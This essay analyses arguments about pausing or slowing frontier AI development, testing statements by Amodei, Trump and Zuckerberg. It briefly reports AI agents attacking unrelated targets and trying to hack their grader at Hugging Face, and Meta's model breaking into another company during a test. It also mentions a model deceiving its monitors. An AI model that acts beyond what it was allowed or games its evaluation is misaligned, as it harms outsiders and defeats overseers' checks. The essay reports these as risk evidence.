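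Some conditions are useless because nobody could observe whether they had been met, such as "once we can trust China". Some people also rightly refuse to name any conditions. For example, a doctor who won't experiment on patients without their consent need not list circumstances in which she would.

### Amodei on the pause of 2023

In 2023 an open letter called on AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

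In September 2026, Amodei explained that he thought a slowdown "made little sense back then" because he doubted developers could have made good use of the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

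This refusal passes most of the tests. It does not depend on what rivals do, because if the time was useless, it would have been useless even with everyone pausing. Amodei was therefore answering the strongest version of the proposal. His reason also implies what would change his mind, and he did change it once he thought the models were worth studying.

But he argues as if alignment research were the only use for the time. In the same essay he says that slowing down now would also give society more time for public deliberation. Governments could have started on that in 2023, and on ways to verify an agreement, which the employees who signed the July 2026 statement were still asking for. Amodei might reply that pausing too early would have looked pointless and made people less willing to pause again. That worry is reasonable, and including it would have made his case stronger.

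He gave this explanation three years after the letter, so it shows how he judges the 2023 proposal today but can't establish why he didn't sign at the time.

### Why he changed his mind

Amodei changed course because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with similar flaws could have caused a catastrophe. He also rejects the idea that this was one company's failure, since Anthropic and others had milder incidents of the same kind.

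Both reasons refer to recent events that outsiders could at least partly check, and both came before the change they are supposed to explain, which is about as much as an essay can show.

Amodei's critics have looked for other motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slower one. It was also about to list its shares and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead may well want everyone to slow down. Alberto reports that some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy before the share sale, while others thought its proposal was far too weak. He took Amodei at his word because he could criticise the plan without doubting its author.

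We can't tell from the essay whether Amodei would have written it if Anthropic had been in fifth place. But Karpf's main question, whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, is fair even if every chief executive is sincere.

### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

The November sentence in which Amodei rejected a pause contains three reasons, and only one of them depends on rivals:

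| Amodei's words | What they claim | Would this count against a pause that China kept too? |
|---|---|---|
| "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" | A one-sided pause would cost too much | No |
| "there are great benefits to AI" | A pause would delay something good | Yes |
| "I believe it is possible to build AI safely" | A pause is unnecessary | Yes |

None of the three describes something people cannot do, so the sentence leaves "infeasible" unexplained. Amodei does name an obstacle in his September plan, the difficulty of verifying that authoritarian governments comply, and Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) describes him as sceptical about bringing China in.

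Alexander wants people in Amodei's position to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if, and only if, it included every relevant party. Their answers would separate the reasons for refusing a pause. Zvi would like Amodei to answer.

If Amodei said yes, he would have a strong reason to spend money on diplomacy and verification. If he said no, better inspections would not change his mind, and his critics would have to argue with him about safety and benefits instead. Zvi presumes he would say no. Amodei might also object to the word "indefinite" and accept a universal pause that ended once developers had shown adequate safeguards. That would be close to the safety thresholds he has already proposed for American law.

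Other people have directly answered much the same question in no more than a few lines. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're not ready*, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He was less sure about a partial pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed even a global pause.

Elster's fox could also call the grapes he can't reach "infeasible and undesirable," so the phrase alone doesn't show that a refusal is reasoned. But Amodei's belief in AI's benefits is older than the current race, so he probably did not talk himself into it to make up for a pause he couldn't have. He says he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

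### How much time does safety need?

Amodei takes the risks of building AI into account, but thinks the right choices can make them "very small". Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so other countries would have to slow down too.

Much of the disagreement about feasibility is therefore about time, and Amodei's figures are hard to reconcile. He wants an extra year or two, but he would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and he says that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Qubit reports that he would protect the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and by acting against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. ChinaTalk's finding that Chinese developers would have less to copy from a slower leader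 also supports his position. If the lead still didn't allow a delay of a year or two, he would need China to slow down as well, which would take an agreement much like the one needed for the pause he calls infeasible.

The measures Amodei has proposed so far would not gain that much time, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland assumes that Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days begins in January 2027 and covers every model improvement. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would then arrive about three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts by a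 group that wants stronger limits.

Amodei also says he would change his answer if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely. In that case, he says, "we would stop". Few executives have promised anything similar. But the condition depends on Anthropic's own belief, and Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would discover that this belief was wrong. Anthropic could make the promise much stronger by publishing a list of test results that would lead it to stop, such as a model that kept deceiving its monitors after repeated retraining.

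Amodei admits that a company that stays ahead to set a good example also speeds up the field, which bears on whether he helped to create the obstacle. He adds that a company that is behind can still influence others by example, though less powerfully. Zvi takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to lead.

### Trump and Zuckerberg

The American president and the head of Meta have said less about their reasons than Amodei has. Their public remarks answer some of the tests:

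| Test | Trump | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest proposal | He rejects any slowdown, including one shorter than the American lead | Meta's own delay of a model is a partial answer to the claim that nobody can wait alone |
| Obstacle | Losing to China | None, since he thinks joint action is unnecessary |
| Risks of racing | He calls the concern a "hoax" | He leaves them to each company |
| Asking others | His officials talk to China but have not publicly proposed a limit | Two of his senior staff signed the July statement |
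| Creating the obstacle | Partly, by letting China buy advanced chips | Does not apply |
| What would change the answer | No condition | No condition |

Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is an argument about China, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* also gives fear of losing ground to China as his reason. If he means it, evidence that a short slowdown would not let China take the lead should interest him. But he has also called the danger a hoax, and if he believes that, he has no reason to slow down, whatever China does.

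His willingness to sell China advanced chips makes it harder to believe that China is the deciding reason. We would expect someone who mainly feared a Chinese victory to withhold them. He may have other reasons to sell, such as winning trade concessions or keeping Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, so we can't tell why his policy fits poorly with what he says.

According to Alberto, Altman responded to Trump's refusal with "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho". Altman was joking, but he treated Trump as someone to tempt rather than convince. Others in the administration have given reasons that critics can address. Vance and Hegseth both weighed the danger of moving too fast against the danger of moving too slowly before choosing speed.

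Zuckerberg, by contrast, does not say that cooperation is impossible. Meta's delay is evidence that a company can hold back one model without a promise from anyone, but it doesn't show what protects the public when the next company chooses not to wait. Meta's model had broken into another company during a test, so Zuckerberg knows that one developer's mistake can hurt outsiders.

Meta is behind, and the wish to catch up could just as easily make him support a joint slowdown as oppose one, because a limit on capability would hold the leaders in place while Meta caught up. Attributing his opposition to that wish is therefore a weak explanation, as guesses about motive can often be made to fit either position.

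### The same tests for those who want to slow down

In 2023, people who all thought AI was dangerous, and might even destroy the world, debated whether to pause its development. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that they could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help. So people can reject a pause after thinking hard about it, and an advocate who assumes that every opponent is greedy or careless has not answered the strongest case against a pause.

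#### Cheating

Lifland has thought about what to do if China refuses, but his plan begins with the United States pausing. The United States would end the pause only when the Chinese government seemed determined to race. A government that wanted to gain time could keep its intentions unclear by negotiating for years. Setting a date to review the pause would help, but China would then know how long it had to hold out.

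Even a pause that nobody broke could change the balance if China kept building chip factories during it. On the rough scale used above, if the American compute advantage fell from 16-fold to fourfold, the lead would shrink by about six months. An agreement could also limit chip production, but inspectors would then have much more to check. If both sides kept building instead, either could move much faster as soon as the agreement collapsed.

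#### Concentrated power

Belrose fears that any world government strong enough to enforce a global ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself. This concern is greater for stricter rules. The partial nuclear test ban needed no world government, because each side could detect the other's explosions from home. A treaty that put every group of more than 16 advanced chips under inspection and banned some research would intrude much more on ordinary life.

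Racing can concentrate power too. Under Plan C, a handful of companies in one country would hold the world's most powerful technology and decide when to release it. Vitalik doubts that they would be wise to trust their own goodness that far. So both advocates and opponents have to compare the power of the inspectors with the power of whoever wins the race.

#### Lost benefits

Every month of delay postpones whatever good AI would do. *Against racing to AGI* opposes racing, but it fairly presents the argument that people are better off having AI sooner if it is safe and very useful.

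Suppose that safe AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century. A two-year delay would lose 2 percent of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of permanent catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. A patient who will die within those two years of a disease that AI might have cured would weigh the delay very differently, and an advocate who gives only the total leaves out that patient's loss.

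#### An agreement that cannot end

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that humanity would stop developing AI and then fail to restart for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people will not forget about it. She admits she may be missing something, because the opposite view seems so strange to her.

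The biologists' pause of 1974 ended within a year, and the rules that replaced it became looser as scientists learned more. But governments sometimes leave limits in place for a long time. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for at least fifty years, although people still knew that fast planes were useful. The people who would have gained from lifting the ban were scattered, and no official had much reason to act. AI companies are much richer and more vocal than the supporters of supersonic planes, so a ban on AI would face far more pressure to lift it.

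Advocates can make an agreement expire unless its members renew it. This reduces the danger of a permanent ban but brings back part of the original problem, because each side will start preparing to race as the expiry date approaches.

### Good reasons can be rationalisations

With a good lawyer's help, an executive could pass all six tests without having considered any alternatives, because the tests rely on what people say, and people can invent reasons after they have decided.

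Often the distinction does not matter, because we can check the argument without considering who makes it. If China would cheat on an agreement, for example, it would do so whether the warning came from a careful analyst or from a shareholder who wants his profits.

Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for the facts. For example, a company may say that a three-month delay would lose it half its customers, when only it has the sales figures. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max. Outsiders would not have found the problem in Boeing's statements.

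We learn more from what people do when their stated reason conflicts with their interest. An executive who opposes a delay because China might catch up should also oppose selling China the chips that would help it do so, even if his company makes money from the sale. People can also commit in advance. If a company says in January which test result would make it stop, and it gets that result in June, we will learn whether it meant what it said.

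### Bad arguments can be right

An American official in 1972 might have dismissed the Biological Weapons Convention by saying that the Soviets always cheat, without reading the text, asking what inspections might achieve, or being able to say what would change his mind. He would have failed almost every test of a reasoned refusal, even though he would have been right that the Soviets would cheat.

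A poor defence of racing doesn't show that slowing down is safe. It leaves that question for someone else to answer. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and could risk being wrong about the Soviets because it still had nuclear weapons. A government that stopped developing AI because someone defended racing badly might have no comparable protection, and it might also be unable to undo the harm if it raced because someone argued badly for slowing down.
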